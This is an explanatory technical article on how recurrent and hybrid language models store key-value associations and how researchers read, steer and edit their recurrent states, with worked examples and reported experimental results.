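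A more general argument is that the exponentials exp(q·k) for different keys are linearly independent functions of the query q, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Someone who knew the softmax numerator Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ for every possible query could in principle work out every distinct key and its value. A store that reproduces this function for any text must therefore grow with the number of distinct keys.

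### One matrix, many possible lists

A summed matrix does not determine its own list of entries. These three lists of writes leave the same memory or almost the same one:

| Writes | Memory | Answer for Ana | Answer for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 under (1, 0) and 20 under (0.6, 0.8) | (22, 16) | 22 | 26 |
| 22 under (1, 0) and 16 under (0, 1) | (22, 16) | 22 | 26 |
| 27.2 under (0.81, 0.59) | (22.03, 16.05) | 22.03 | 26.06 |

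Someone who saw only the numbers 22 and 16 couldn't tell whether the text had given one code or two. This ambiguity is the main obstacle to inspecting a recurrent state.

Values in a real model are vectors, which helps a little. If the model has made only one write, the matrix reveals the directions of its key and value. With two or more writes, the ambiguity returns, because

V Kᵀ = (V A)(A⁻¹ Kᵀ)

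for any invertible matrix A. The right-hand side describes a different list of keys and values with exactly the same sum. A singular value decomposition picks out one such list, but its keys are always orthogonal, so it can't recover keys that overlapped when the model wrote them. For the memory (22, 16), it gives the single write in the last row, up to rounding.

The sum also loses the order and number of the writes. Adding them in any order gives the same result, and writing 10 twice under one key has the same effect as writing 20 once. If a later sentence changes Ana's code to 30, the additive rule adds 30 to the 10 already there.

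The model has no access to the missing list either. A head reads the matrix only by multiplying it by queries, so two texts that leave the same matrix have the same effect through that head from then on. An engineer can predict the head's output from the matrix and the query alone, but would need the list to find out what the text contained or to remove one fact without disturbing the others.

An engineer who knows the keys can remove the ambiguity. If the keys were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the second number in the memory gives Ben's code as 16/0.8 = 20, and the first gives Ana's as 22 − 0.6 × 20 = 10. This works as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others, which limits it to 128 keys in a head of width 128. The engineer has to get the keys from somewhere other than the final matrix, such as a record made while the model was reading.

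### Activation or weight?

The matrix is like an activation in that the model computes it from its present input and discards it when the session ends, but the model also multiplies vectors by it, as it does with a weight. *Learning to Control Rapidly Changing Synaptic Connections* (Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) emphasizes the similarity to weights and contrasts short-term memory in connections with short-term memory in neurons. A layer with d units can hold d numbers in its activity but d² in its connections.

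The matrix can be described either as weights or as state. Irie and Gershman note that flattening it into one long vector would make the layer a linear recurrent network with an ordinary state. As early as 1943, McCulloch and Pitts proposed that loops of neurons could replace changeable synapses.

In one respect, the matrix in linear attention is less like a weight than Hinton and Plaut's fast weights were. Each of their fast weights was added to a long-term weight on the same connection. The linear attention matrix starts at zero, so everything in it comes from the current text, although the slow weights determine how the model encodes that text.

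A researcher can inspect the matrix as an activation, by training a probe on its entries, or as a weight, by multiplying it by chosen queries and examining the output. Neither method can recover distinctions lost in the sum.

### A possible counterpart in the brain

Irie and Gershman describe a "necessarily speculative" way that synapses could implement the additive rule. It involves two kinds of receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. AMPA receptors open quickly and largely determine how strongly one neuron drives another. NMDA receptors let calcium into the receiving neuron.

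In the proposal, the strength of the AMPA receptors between sending neuron i and receiving neuron j is the fast weight W_ji. The strength of the NMDA receptors, U_ji, changes more slowly. If kᵢ is the sending neuron's firing rate, the calcium level in the receiving neuron is

v_j = Σᵢ U_ji kᵢ,

and the fast weight changes in proportion to v_j kᵢ. The firing rates act as the key and the calcium levels as the value.

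Some of the biology is consistent with this mechanism. AMPA receptors can change within seconds, and the change depends on calcium. NMDA receptors usually change more slowly, and each type can change without the other. These facts make the mechanism possible, but they don't show that brains use it to store new pairings.

The proposal also makes simplifications that limit what the synapses could store. The same firing pattern serves as key and query, and U turns it into the value, so the same key always produces the same value unless U changes. The synapses could link Ana to 10 in one conversation and to 20 in another only if the firing pattern already included the code. Real calcium levels also don't depend linearly on the input, and Irie and Gershman say their equations leave out features such as randomness and the time window for plasticity.

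They mention a second candidate that avoids the first problem, a form of plasticity in the hippocampus. One region supplies the key and another supplies the value, so the value doesn't have to follow from the key.

Facilitation is a weaker parallel to fast weights than fast Hebbian plasticity is, because in the synaptic theory of working memory, facilitation depends only on the sending neuron. Ba and colleagues, however, include facilitation among the biological reasons for fast weights and say that such mechanisms are specific to each synapse.

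It is also unclear what in the brain would correspond to the slow network that computes the keys and values. Irie and Schmidhuber say it may be biologically "fictive", while Irie and Gershman suggest it could stand for molecular processes inside cells.

The two kinds of memory also fade differently. Facilitation weakens within seconds even if nothing new arrives. A fast-weight matrix changes only when the model processes a token, so it stays the same through a pause of any length. Under the purely additive rule, old writes never fade and keep interfering with new ones until the end of the text.

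## How recurrent states are overwritten and forgotten

Newer recurrent layers limit this interference in two ways, and many current models use both. One is to shrink the whole matrix a little at every token, so that old writes fade. The other is to read what the matrix already returns for a key before writing a new value under it.

### Decay

RetNet, a recurrent design from 2023, multiplies the old matrix by a fixed number α between 0 and 1 before each write:

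W_t = α W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

After n more tokens, a write keeps αⁿ of its strength. With α = 0.99, the strength halves about every 69 tokens, and almost nothing remains after 1,000. In Mamba-2, a later design, the layer computes a new α_t from its input at each token (Irie and Gershman list the update rule). It can therefore learn to preserve its memory through one sentence and clear most of it at the next. Researchers call a number that controls memory this way a gate.

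Take the example with overlapping keys, where Ana's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the layer halves the matrix just before it writes Ben's code. The memory shrinks from (10, 0) to (5, 0) and then becomes

(5, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (17, 16).

Ben's query returns 23, which is closer to 20 than the 26 that the additive rule gave. Ana's query returns 17, but only 5 comes from Ana's code and 12 comes from Ben's. Decay reduces the interference of old items with new ones, but it also weakens the old items and leaves them more exposed to interference.

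### The delta rule

DeltaNet, the design that Schlag and colleagues proposed, writes only the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns:

W_t = W_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The gate β_t sets the write strength. If the key has length 1, then β_t = 1 makes the memory return exactly the new value for that key, and β_t = 0 leaves the memory unchanged. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) describes the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖W k_t − v_t‖².

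With β = 1, the memory is (10, 0) after Ana's code. Ben's key then returns 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 14 short of the right answer, so the layer writes 14 instead of 20:

(10, 0) + 14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (18.4, 11.2)

Ben's query now returns 0.6 × 18.4 + 0.8 × 11.2 = 20, which is correct. Ana's returns 18.4 instead of 10. That is closer than the 22 she got under the additive rule, but the delta rule checks only the key it is writing to, so it can't prevent the write from corrupting the values returned for other keys.

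Repeating the codes reduces the error. Ana's query returns 13.0 after the text gives both codes a second time, and 11.1 after a third. The memory gradually approaches (10, 17.5), the matrix that returns the correct code for both queries.

### Combining the two

The delta rule corrects one association at a time. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule has no general way to clear stale information. Gated DeltaNet therefore applies decay first and then the delta rule, and two later designs give the layer finer control over each step. In the table, W̃ is the old memory after any decay, D_t is a diagonal matrix of decay rates, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

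| Layer | W̃ | New memory W_t | What the gates control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | α_t W_{t−1} | W̃ + v_t k_tᵀ | α: how much of the whole matrix to keep |
| DeltaNet | W_{t−1} | W̃ + β_t (v_t − W̃k_t) k_tᵀ | β: how far to move the stored value toward the new one |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t W_{t−1} | W̃ + β_t (v_t − W̃k_t) k_tᵀ | α and β, as above |
| Kimi Delta Attention | W_{t−1} D_t | W̃ + β_t (v_t − W̃k_t) k_tᵀ | D: how much of each column to keep; β, as above |
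| Gated DeltaNet-2 | W_{t−1} D_t | W̃ + (w_t ⊙ v_t − W̃(b_t ⊙ k_t)) k_tᵀ | D, as above; b: which parts of the key to use for erasing; w: which parts of the value to write |

In Gated DeltaNet, a single number α scales a head's whole state matrix, so the layer can't forget one stale topic without weakening everything else in that head. Kimi Delta Attention gives each column of the matrix its own decay rate. Each column corresponds to one entry in the key, so associations whose keys use different entries can fade at different speeds.

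Kimi Delta Attention uses one number, β, to set both how much old content to remove and how much new content to add. Gated DeltaNet-2 controls these separately, with b for removal and w for addition. Setting b to 0 and w to 1 adds a value without erasing anything, and the reverse settings erase without adding.

Researchers have not settled which design works best. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and got the best overall results from Gated DeltaNet-2, especially when a model had to tell several keys apart in a long text. Cerruti and colleagues compared models with 350 million parameters and found that Kimi Delta Attention had the lowest prediction error.

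### How much of the matrix the models use

A matrix of 128 by 128 numbers can hold up to 128 independent directions. In practice, a few strong directions often dominate the state. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, measure this with the effective rank, which they compute from the singular values σᵢ, the strengths of the matrix's directions:

effective rank = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁²

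Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. If all 128 directions are equally strong, the effective rank is 128. If three directions have strengths 10, 3 and 1 and the rest have strength zero, the effective rank is only 1.1.

Like earlier researchers, Nazari and Rusch found that trained models have states of low effective rank. They then removed half of the numbers in every key and query, which halves the state, and briefly retrained the models. In a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on a set of general language tests fell only from 59.4% to about 58%. Accuracy was still 57.8% when the numbers to remove were chosen at random.

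Pruning harmed retrieval much more than it harmed the prediction of ordinary text. One of the better pruning methods lowered the same model's score from 81.3 to 61.9 on a test that hides one fact in 4,000 tokens of other text, and from 38.8 to 27.5 on RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks. The part of the state that seemed unnecessary for predicting ordinary text was therefore still useful for looking up particular facts. A researcher who studies only the strongest directions of a state could miss such facts.

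Low effective rank also makes it harder to read the memory by multiplying it by chosen queries. Nazari and Rusch prove that, in the worst case, a small relative error in the query grows by a factor of at least 1/√u in the output, where u is the effective rank divided by its maximum. If u is 4%, a 1% error in the query can become an error of 5% or more in the output. The worst case occurs when the query points along a weak direction of the matrix and the error points along a strong one.

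### How many pairs a small state can hold

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained networks of about 29,000 parameters to read a list of key-value pairs and then give the values for some of the keys. The recurrent state was a 32-by-32 matrix, which holds 1,024 numbers. At most 32 keys can be orthogonal in a matrix of that size, so a list of 32 pairs should be about the longest the state can store without interference between pairs.

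The results depended heavily on a component outside the matrix, the short convolution that many recurrent layers include. It mixes each token's query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. In a list such as "Ana=10", it can put information about "Ana" into the key at "10". The table gives the networks' accuracy on 32 pairs, where guessing a random value from the list scores about 7%.

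| Layer | Without the convolution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 52% | 98% |
| Mamba-2 | 15% | 59% |

The delta rule contributed less than the convolution. In a third type of layer, switching on a term that erases old content much as the delta rule does raised accuracy from 39% to 65% without the convolution, but only from 96% to 99% with it. With 16 pairs and the convolution, accuracy was above 99.9% whether or not the term was on. The values came from only 26 possible tokens, so the networks could still choose the right one despite some interference.

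The same kinds of networks failed at a task that looks easier, in which they read four pairs, then distracting tokens, then a question about one pair. With the usual training, they scored no better than chance even on the shortest texts of 64 tokens, while a two-layer attention network solved the task. Boesch and Wee got perfect accuracy from an unchanged network by varying the distance between the pairs and the question during training. This method worked in 7 of 10 training runs, compared with 1 of 10 without it. A recurrent model's failure to recall a fact is therefore weak evidence that its fixed-size state is too small. These networks were very small, and the results may not carry over to language models.

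### The layout of a hybrid model

Most designers of hybrid models keep some softmax attention so that the model can still look up individual tokens. Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers. According to Qwen's description, they form 12 groups, each with three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, for a total of 36 recurrent layers and 12 attention layers.

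NVIDIA's documentation gives the dimensions needed to compare the two stores. Each recurrent layer has 32 value heads of width 128, so the recurrent state has

36 × 32 × 128 × 128 = 18,874,368 numbers.

Each attention layer has 2 key-value heads of width 256, so every token adds

2 × 12 × 2 × 256 = 12,288 numbers

to the attention cache. The cache is as large as the recurrent state after 1,536 tokens, and at the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens it is about 171 times larger. If all 48 layers used attention of this kind, the cache would be four times larger still.

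The same team kept the three-to-one ratio in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a successor from August 2026. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests this choice on three versions of a 28-layer model. The hybrid with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for full attention and 51.2% for a hybrid whose other layers could attend only to the last 128 tokens. These results show that replacing most of the attention layers needn't make a model worse overall, but they provide little evidence about retrieval from long texts, because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge, mathematics and programming.

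### What each type of layer can hold

Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves that recurrent and attention layers complement each other on an artificial task. A model reads a string of n bits and then learns which position it will be asked about. Its answer must combine the bit at that position with the parity of the whole string (whether the number of ones is odd or even). A recurrent layer can track parity in a tiny state, because each new bit either flips it or leaves it unchanged, and attention can look up the requested bit. A hybrid with one recurrent and two attention layers can therefore answer immediately, whereas a model with only attention must first write out many intermediate steps.

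A purely recurrent model needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, because it doesn't know the position in advance and so has to store nearly the whole string. Real models are far from this limit. At 16 bits per number, Qwen3-Next's recurrent state has about 300 million bits, while a text of 262,144 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 words needs at most 4.5 million, so the whole text would fit in principle. The practical difficulty is writing it to the state and reading it back through sums of overlapping keys.

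Exact retrieval also depended on attention in experiments on trained hybrids. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off the attention heads in three hybrids, two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba. All three then failed completely to find a fact hidden in a longer text, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Jamba retrieved nearly perfectly with about 15% of its heads left on. With no attention, it lost 6.6 points on a test of basic language understanding and about 42 points on MMLU, a harder exam covering many subjects.

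Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because a model can fail at retrieval without attention even if its recurrent layers are equally necessary. The experiment also used older recurrent layers without the delta rule.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers do help models retrieve in-context information. They gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same three-to-one layout, switching off the first three recurrent layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, even with all the attention layers intact. A simple fixed transformation of each token could replace these layers in this task, so they were probably preparing the tokens for attention rather than storing the pairs.

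Another group of three recurrent layers determined which pair the model looked up. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, stopping just before the last token. They then copied these three layers' recurrent states from one run to the other and let the model continue. In 99% of cases, it answered the other prompt's question. When they instead replaced only the input to these layers at the last token, the answer never changed. The cache held the list of pairs, and the recurrent state held information about which key the question named.

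This division of labor may be common to different kinds of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in a Granite model, which uses Mamba-2, with layers from a Qwen model, connected by fitted linear maps. The altered model answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when they removed the layers without replacing them. In larger models, this function is spread over more layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, copying the outputs of any single group of recurrent layers could not redirect the answer, but copying those of five groups together did so 98% of the time. All of these prompts were short, and recurrent layers may have other functions in long ones.

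### What a final state leaves out

The delta rule makes a recurrent memory more accurate, but it also removes evidence of what the model has read. Suppose a text gives Ana's code as 10 and later changes it to 30. With β = 1, the memory goes from (10, 0) to (30, 0), the same as if the text had never mentioned 10. An attention cache would still have an entry for the old code.

When β is below 1, part of the old value remains. With β = 0.9, the second write leaves 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. As with the additive rule, the final number doesn't show whether the text gave one code or two.

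Later writes also change how the memory encodes the items that remain. Right after the model reads Ana's code, the memory stores it as (10, 0). Ben's write at full strength then removes whatever Ben's key would retrieve, which changes the contribution of Ana's code to (6.4, −4.8). Adding Ben's 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12, 16) gives the (18.4, 11.2) from before. A probe trained on states saved immediately after a fact may therefore fail on states saved later, even if the fact is still stored.

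In this case, Ana's code is still recoverable. The query (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to Ben's key, returns 18.4 − 8.4 = 10. The delta rule changes the memory only along the key it writes to, so the part of Ana's entry that is orthogonal to Ben's key survives intact. The model's ordinary query for Ana doesn't recover the code, and an analyst who relied on that query would wrongly conclude that the memory had lost it. With decay, the surviving part would also shrink at every token.

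A sum of writes can be misleading for a similar reason. Nazari and Rusch show that the delta rule is equivalent to adding corrected values, β_t (v_t − W_{t−1} k_t), to the matrix. The same sentence about Ben can therefore produce different writes, depending on what the model read before it. Ben's code is 20, but the correction under his key was 14, and it would have been 8 if Ana's code had been 20 instead of 10.

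In a hybrid model, a researcher also has to decide which store to search. The pairing of Ana with 10 may be in the attention cache, a recurrent state, or both, and the cached keys and values can contain information from a recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues' experiment shows how decoding one store alone can be misleading. Someone who decoded only the cache would find every pair but not which one the model was about to use. Someone who decoded only the relevant recurrent states might learn that the question was about mango but not that the answer was wood.

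## Reading concepts from the recurrent state

Researchers could read words from a transformer's residual stream years before they could read them from a recurrent state. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early attempt to apply transformer tools to Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language model. It tested steering, probes and the tuned lens. The tuned lens is a variant of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. Most of the tools worked, although steering often had a weaker effect than in transformers of the same size. Probes could recover the right answer from a Mamba model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.

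The lens and the probes read only the residual stream, and only steering acted on the recurrent state. To make a steering direction, Paulo and colleagues subtracted an RWKV model's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French". They added half the difference to the state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. They could change the output by editing the state, but they had no lens to list the words a state contained.

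### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. That works poorly in early layers, because a model represents the same concept differently at different depths. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the remaining layers would transform the vector.

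If someone slightly changes the residual vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the final residual vectors at that position and all later ones change too. For small changes the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

They then applied the model's usual last steps to the result:

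word scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a final residual vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens. The derivative from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging across prompts keeps mainly the general tendency. The top words are those the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, so they can include concepts the model never writes down.

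Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The readable part of the residual stream typically consisted of about 25 word directions at a time and never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

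Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of concepts to the "global workspace" in some theories of the brain, a shared store that many processes can read. They add that because of attention, a transformer's workspace doesn't have to carry information from token to token, and they liken this to the silent memories that neuroscientists look for. A purely recurrent model has no attention cache, so its state has to carry that information.

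The lens has several limits, most of which would also apply to a recurrent state. It has one direction per token, so a concept like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without their relations, so it couldn't show whether Ana's code is 10 or 20. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some readouts, and readouts from the first third of the layers were mostly noise.

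A concept may also appear in the readout when the model isn't using it for the current task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answers to questions about the language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

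### Fitting the lens to a state

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) extended the lens to Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3, all with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They flattened each layer's recurrent state into one long vector and averaged the derivative of the final residual vectors with respect to that vector, again over a thousand prompts. The method needs no labels because it uses only derivatives of the unchanged model.

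A state can affect the output in two ways. The layer reads it at the current token, and it also passes what remains of it to the next token, where the layer reads it again. Wang and Reid fitted a full-path lens that includes both routes and a readout-only lens that includes only the first. Suppose two numbers in a state affect the layer's output equally, but one keeps 90% of its value at each token and the other keeps 50%. The readout-only lens weights both by 1. In a long text, the full-path lens weights the first number by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the second by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so it emphasizes information that will last.

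The definition of the readout-only lens suggests why it would have trouble with pairings. A recurrent layer reads its state by multiplying it by a query, so the derivative depends on the query. The lens averages this derivative over many texts, so it reads the state roughly as an average query would. If the queries for Ana and Ben are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which returns half of the value vector for "10" and half of the vector for "20". Both words could rank high, but the readout wouldn't connect either to Ana.

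### Concepts the model never states

To test the lenses, Wang and Reid used six families of prompts from the earlier work, with 55 to 107 prompts in each. Every prompt has at least one known intermediate concept, such as the result of the first step in a sum. They recorded each concept's best rank in any layer. A lens scores 1 if it ranks every concept first in at least one layer, and 0 if it never ranks one in the top 100. A concept whose best rank is 10 contributes about 0.5.

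The table gives the scores for Mamba-2, with the full-path lens applied to the state. The combined column uses the sum of the Jacobian readings of the state and the residual stream, after scaling them to equal length.

| Task | State | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, logit lens | Combined | State, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
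| Multilingual mapping | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The last column is a control. A lens could rank some concepts well by luck because there are 63 layers to choose from, so Wang and Reid also applied it after shuffling the state's numbers into a fixed wrong order. Scores then fell close to zero in most families, which shows that the readings depend on where each number sits in the state. For poetry, the real score was only 0.052 above the shuffled one.

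The state's large lead on order of operations is partly due to the Jacobian lens reading Mamba-2's residual stream poorly on this task. The logit lens scored 0.647 on the same stream and the tuned lens scored 0.666, which reduces the state's lead from 0.34 to 0.13 when the tuned lens is used for comparison. The Jacobian lens scored 0.736 on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size, so the intermediate results of a sum are not generally hard to read from a residual stream. In Mamba-2, they were still easier to read from the state.

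In the other three models, the state scored higher than the Jacobian reading of the residual stream in four or five of the six families. This count slightly favors the state, because Wang and Reid took the better of the state lenses for each family. Adding the state's reading to the residual one improved the scores in at least five families in every model, so the two readings capture partly different concepts. The scores all exclude concepts without a single-token name. For Mamba-2, that removed 34 of the 428 concepts in the multilingual family and none in the two-step questions.

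### Following a concept through a prompt

Wang and Reid also tracked concepts from token to token. One prompt for Mamba-2 was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". By the end of "Needle", both lenses showed "Seattle", which is not in the prompt. At the tokens for "its northern border", "Seattle" dropped out of the residual stream's top 100 in every layer, and it returned to first place in the stream only at the last token. In layer 28's recurrent state, it ranked first the whole time.

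The recurrent state seems to keep information that the residual stream loses for a few tokens. However, the question depends on Washington, so the model may not have needed Seattle to answer "Canada".

Mamba-2 showed a different pattern on another prompt, where it had to give the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state's top 100. The model still correctly answered 5. It may have worked out the month only when it needed it, or the state may have held it in a form that the lens couldn't read. Both prompts are selected examples, and Wang and Reid don't report how often each pattern occurs.

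### Words from a long list

To test persistence more broadly, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words, such as 20 countries followed by first names, surnames and cities. At each point they counted how many of the words so far appeared among the state lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of a list, this count averaged 7.5 for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for the version of Mamba-3 they tested.

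Using lenses on the residual streams of two comparison models, Wang and Reid found fewer words, 2.1 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.7 in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. But a transformer keeps earlier words in its attention cache, which they didn't read. By the resumption test, they compared the recurrent models' memory with the transformers' scratch work. The Qwen figure may leave out even more, because Qwen3.6-27B may not be a pure transformer. Wang and Reid class it as a transformer, but its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, has recurrent layers. If Qwen3.6-27B has them too, they didn't read its recurrent states either.

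The counts also depend heavily on the method. Mamba-2's count rose from 3.1 to 6.7 when the researchers read 63 layers rather than 23. When they instead broke the lens's output into up to 25 word directions, they found 18.6 words for Mamba-2 and 18.7 for Mamba-1. These counts measure how many words a lens can recover, not how many the state contains.

Some of the matches could be guesses. If a state recorded only that the list contained countries, a lens might show common countries, and a few of them would be on the list. Wang and Reid saved the counts but not the words, so the results can't show whether the lens recovered old words, recent ones or likely ones.

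Experiments on hybrid models suggest that recurrent states can preserve a general impression of a list. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrid models a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow", and then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent states. With only the recurrent states left, the models often wrongly identified "sleep" as a word on the list. They made a similar mistake with "sunlight" after a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the cache left, they correctly identified both words as absent.

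### Steering a model through its state

Wang and Reid edited the readable directions to test whether they affect the output. In one test, they gave the model a few example questions and answers, then had it name a country. Suppose the model would output "Canada" and the researcher wants "Brazil". The lens supplies a direction in the state for each word, a for "Canada" and b for "Brazil".

Gurnee and colleagues had exchanged the two coordinates, which can backfire. If the state has a coordinate of 1 for "Canada" and 3 for "Brazil", the exchange leaves 3 for "Canada" and 1 for "Brazil". Wang and Reid therefore propose sign-guarded steering, which always pushes toward the new word:

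x_new = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Here x is the flattened state, and a and b have length 1. All the edits in the table below changed only the recurrent state. In the first two results columns, an edit succeeded if it moved the new word into the model's five most likely next words. Nemotron-3.5 is a hybrid model from NVIDIA that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

| Model | New word in top five, exchange | New word in top five, guarded | Right two-step answer, guarded | Named the injected word |
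|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 31 of 446 | 290 of 446 | 1 of 90 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 1 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 2 of 90 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 7 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 0 of 621 | 489 of 621 | 5 of 90 | 93 of 99 |

Random edits of the same size as the guarded ones almost never worked, with at most 17 successes in 621 trials, so the direction of an edit matters. The comparison between the two methods is less informative because the guarded edits and the exchanges differ in size. When Wang and Reid held the guarded edits in Mamba-2 to a small fixed size, successes fell from 258 to 49 of 335, though the new word still moved up the ranking in 332 trials. Much of the success in the table therefore comes from the size of the edits.

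### Saying a concept and reasoning with it

The two-step test was more demanding. If the researcher replaces Einstein with Newton in the model's state during a question about Einstein's first name, the model should answer "Isaac". State edits rarely achieved this in models other than Mamba-3. In Mamba-3, they produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, but in one of those 16 the unedited model already gave that answer. In one successful trial, the researchers replaced "elephant" with "snake" and the model correctly answered "tongue".

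Editing the residual stream as well made the results worse. Mamba-3 then produced the requested answer in none of the 90 trials, and in 74 of them it output the new concept itself, such as "snake". This may be because a strong push toward a word makes the model output it at once instead of using it, but Wang and Reid don't have the evidence to establish the cause.

Even without an edit, the three Mamba models each answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly, and Nemotron answered 49. An edit may therefore fail because the model doesn't know the fact about the new concept, even if it used the edited state. The higher success rates in the Claude models came from residual-stream edits in much more capable systems, so they don't show whether recurrent states are harder to redirect.

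### Naming an injected word

In the last test in the table, Wang and Reid told the model that a researcher might insert a thought into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model processed the question, they added the direction for a word to its states. They also wrote the start of its reply, which said that the model had detected a thought and that the thought was about a word. This text stopped after an opening quotation mark, so the model only had to predict the next word.

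The injected word was Nemotron's top prediction in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-1's in none. Injecting "lightning" moved it from 25,338th to first in Nemotron's predictions. Something added to the state can therefore last through the rest of the prompt and determine the output. Because the reply already claimed a detection, the test doesn't show that the model would have detected the injection on its own. The injections were also eight times the normal size of the activations.

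How well the lens could read a model's state did not predict these reports. Mamba-1 had the most readable list words by rank but made no successful reports, while the lens could read only 3.1 list words from Nemotron's state.

### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

Wang and Reid also tried to delete concepts by removing up to ten lens directions from Mamba-2's states at every token in 33 middle layers. The model still answered all 37 questions it had originally answered correctly.

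*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why such a result can't establish that a model can do without the information. Jiang studied networks that track a quantity as they read, such as the parity of a string of bits. In a small Mamba network, a probe on the residual stream read the parity with 98.7% accuracy. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a newly trained probe read the parity with 98.8% accuracy.

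This can happen when a vector contains the same information more than once. If both coordinates of (y, y) encode the parity and the first probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The network can still use the second coordinate, and a new probe can find it. But if the network relied on the first coordinate, it may fail even though the second still encodes the parity.

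A pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same task, could also perform it after any single probe direction was deleted. Yet patching the residual stream at layer 22 from one run into another recovered 97.5% of the difference in output between the runs. A patch replaces all copies of the information at once, while deleting one direction leaves some in place.

Jiang then deleted probe directions one after another, training a new probe each time. Removing 256 of the 768 dimensions this way reduced the pretrained Mamba's above-chance accuracy by 89%, while removing 256 random dimensions reduced it by 1.3%. So the network did depend on this information, though it had seemed not to.

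All of these edits were to the residual stream, so they don't show how recurrent states would respond. But they suggest that after deleting the ten directions in Mamba-2, a researcher could train a new probe on the edited states to see whether the concept had survived.

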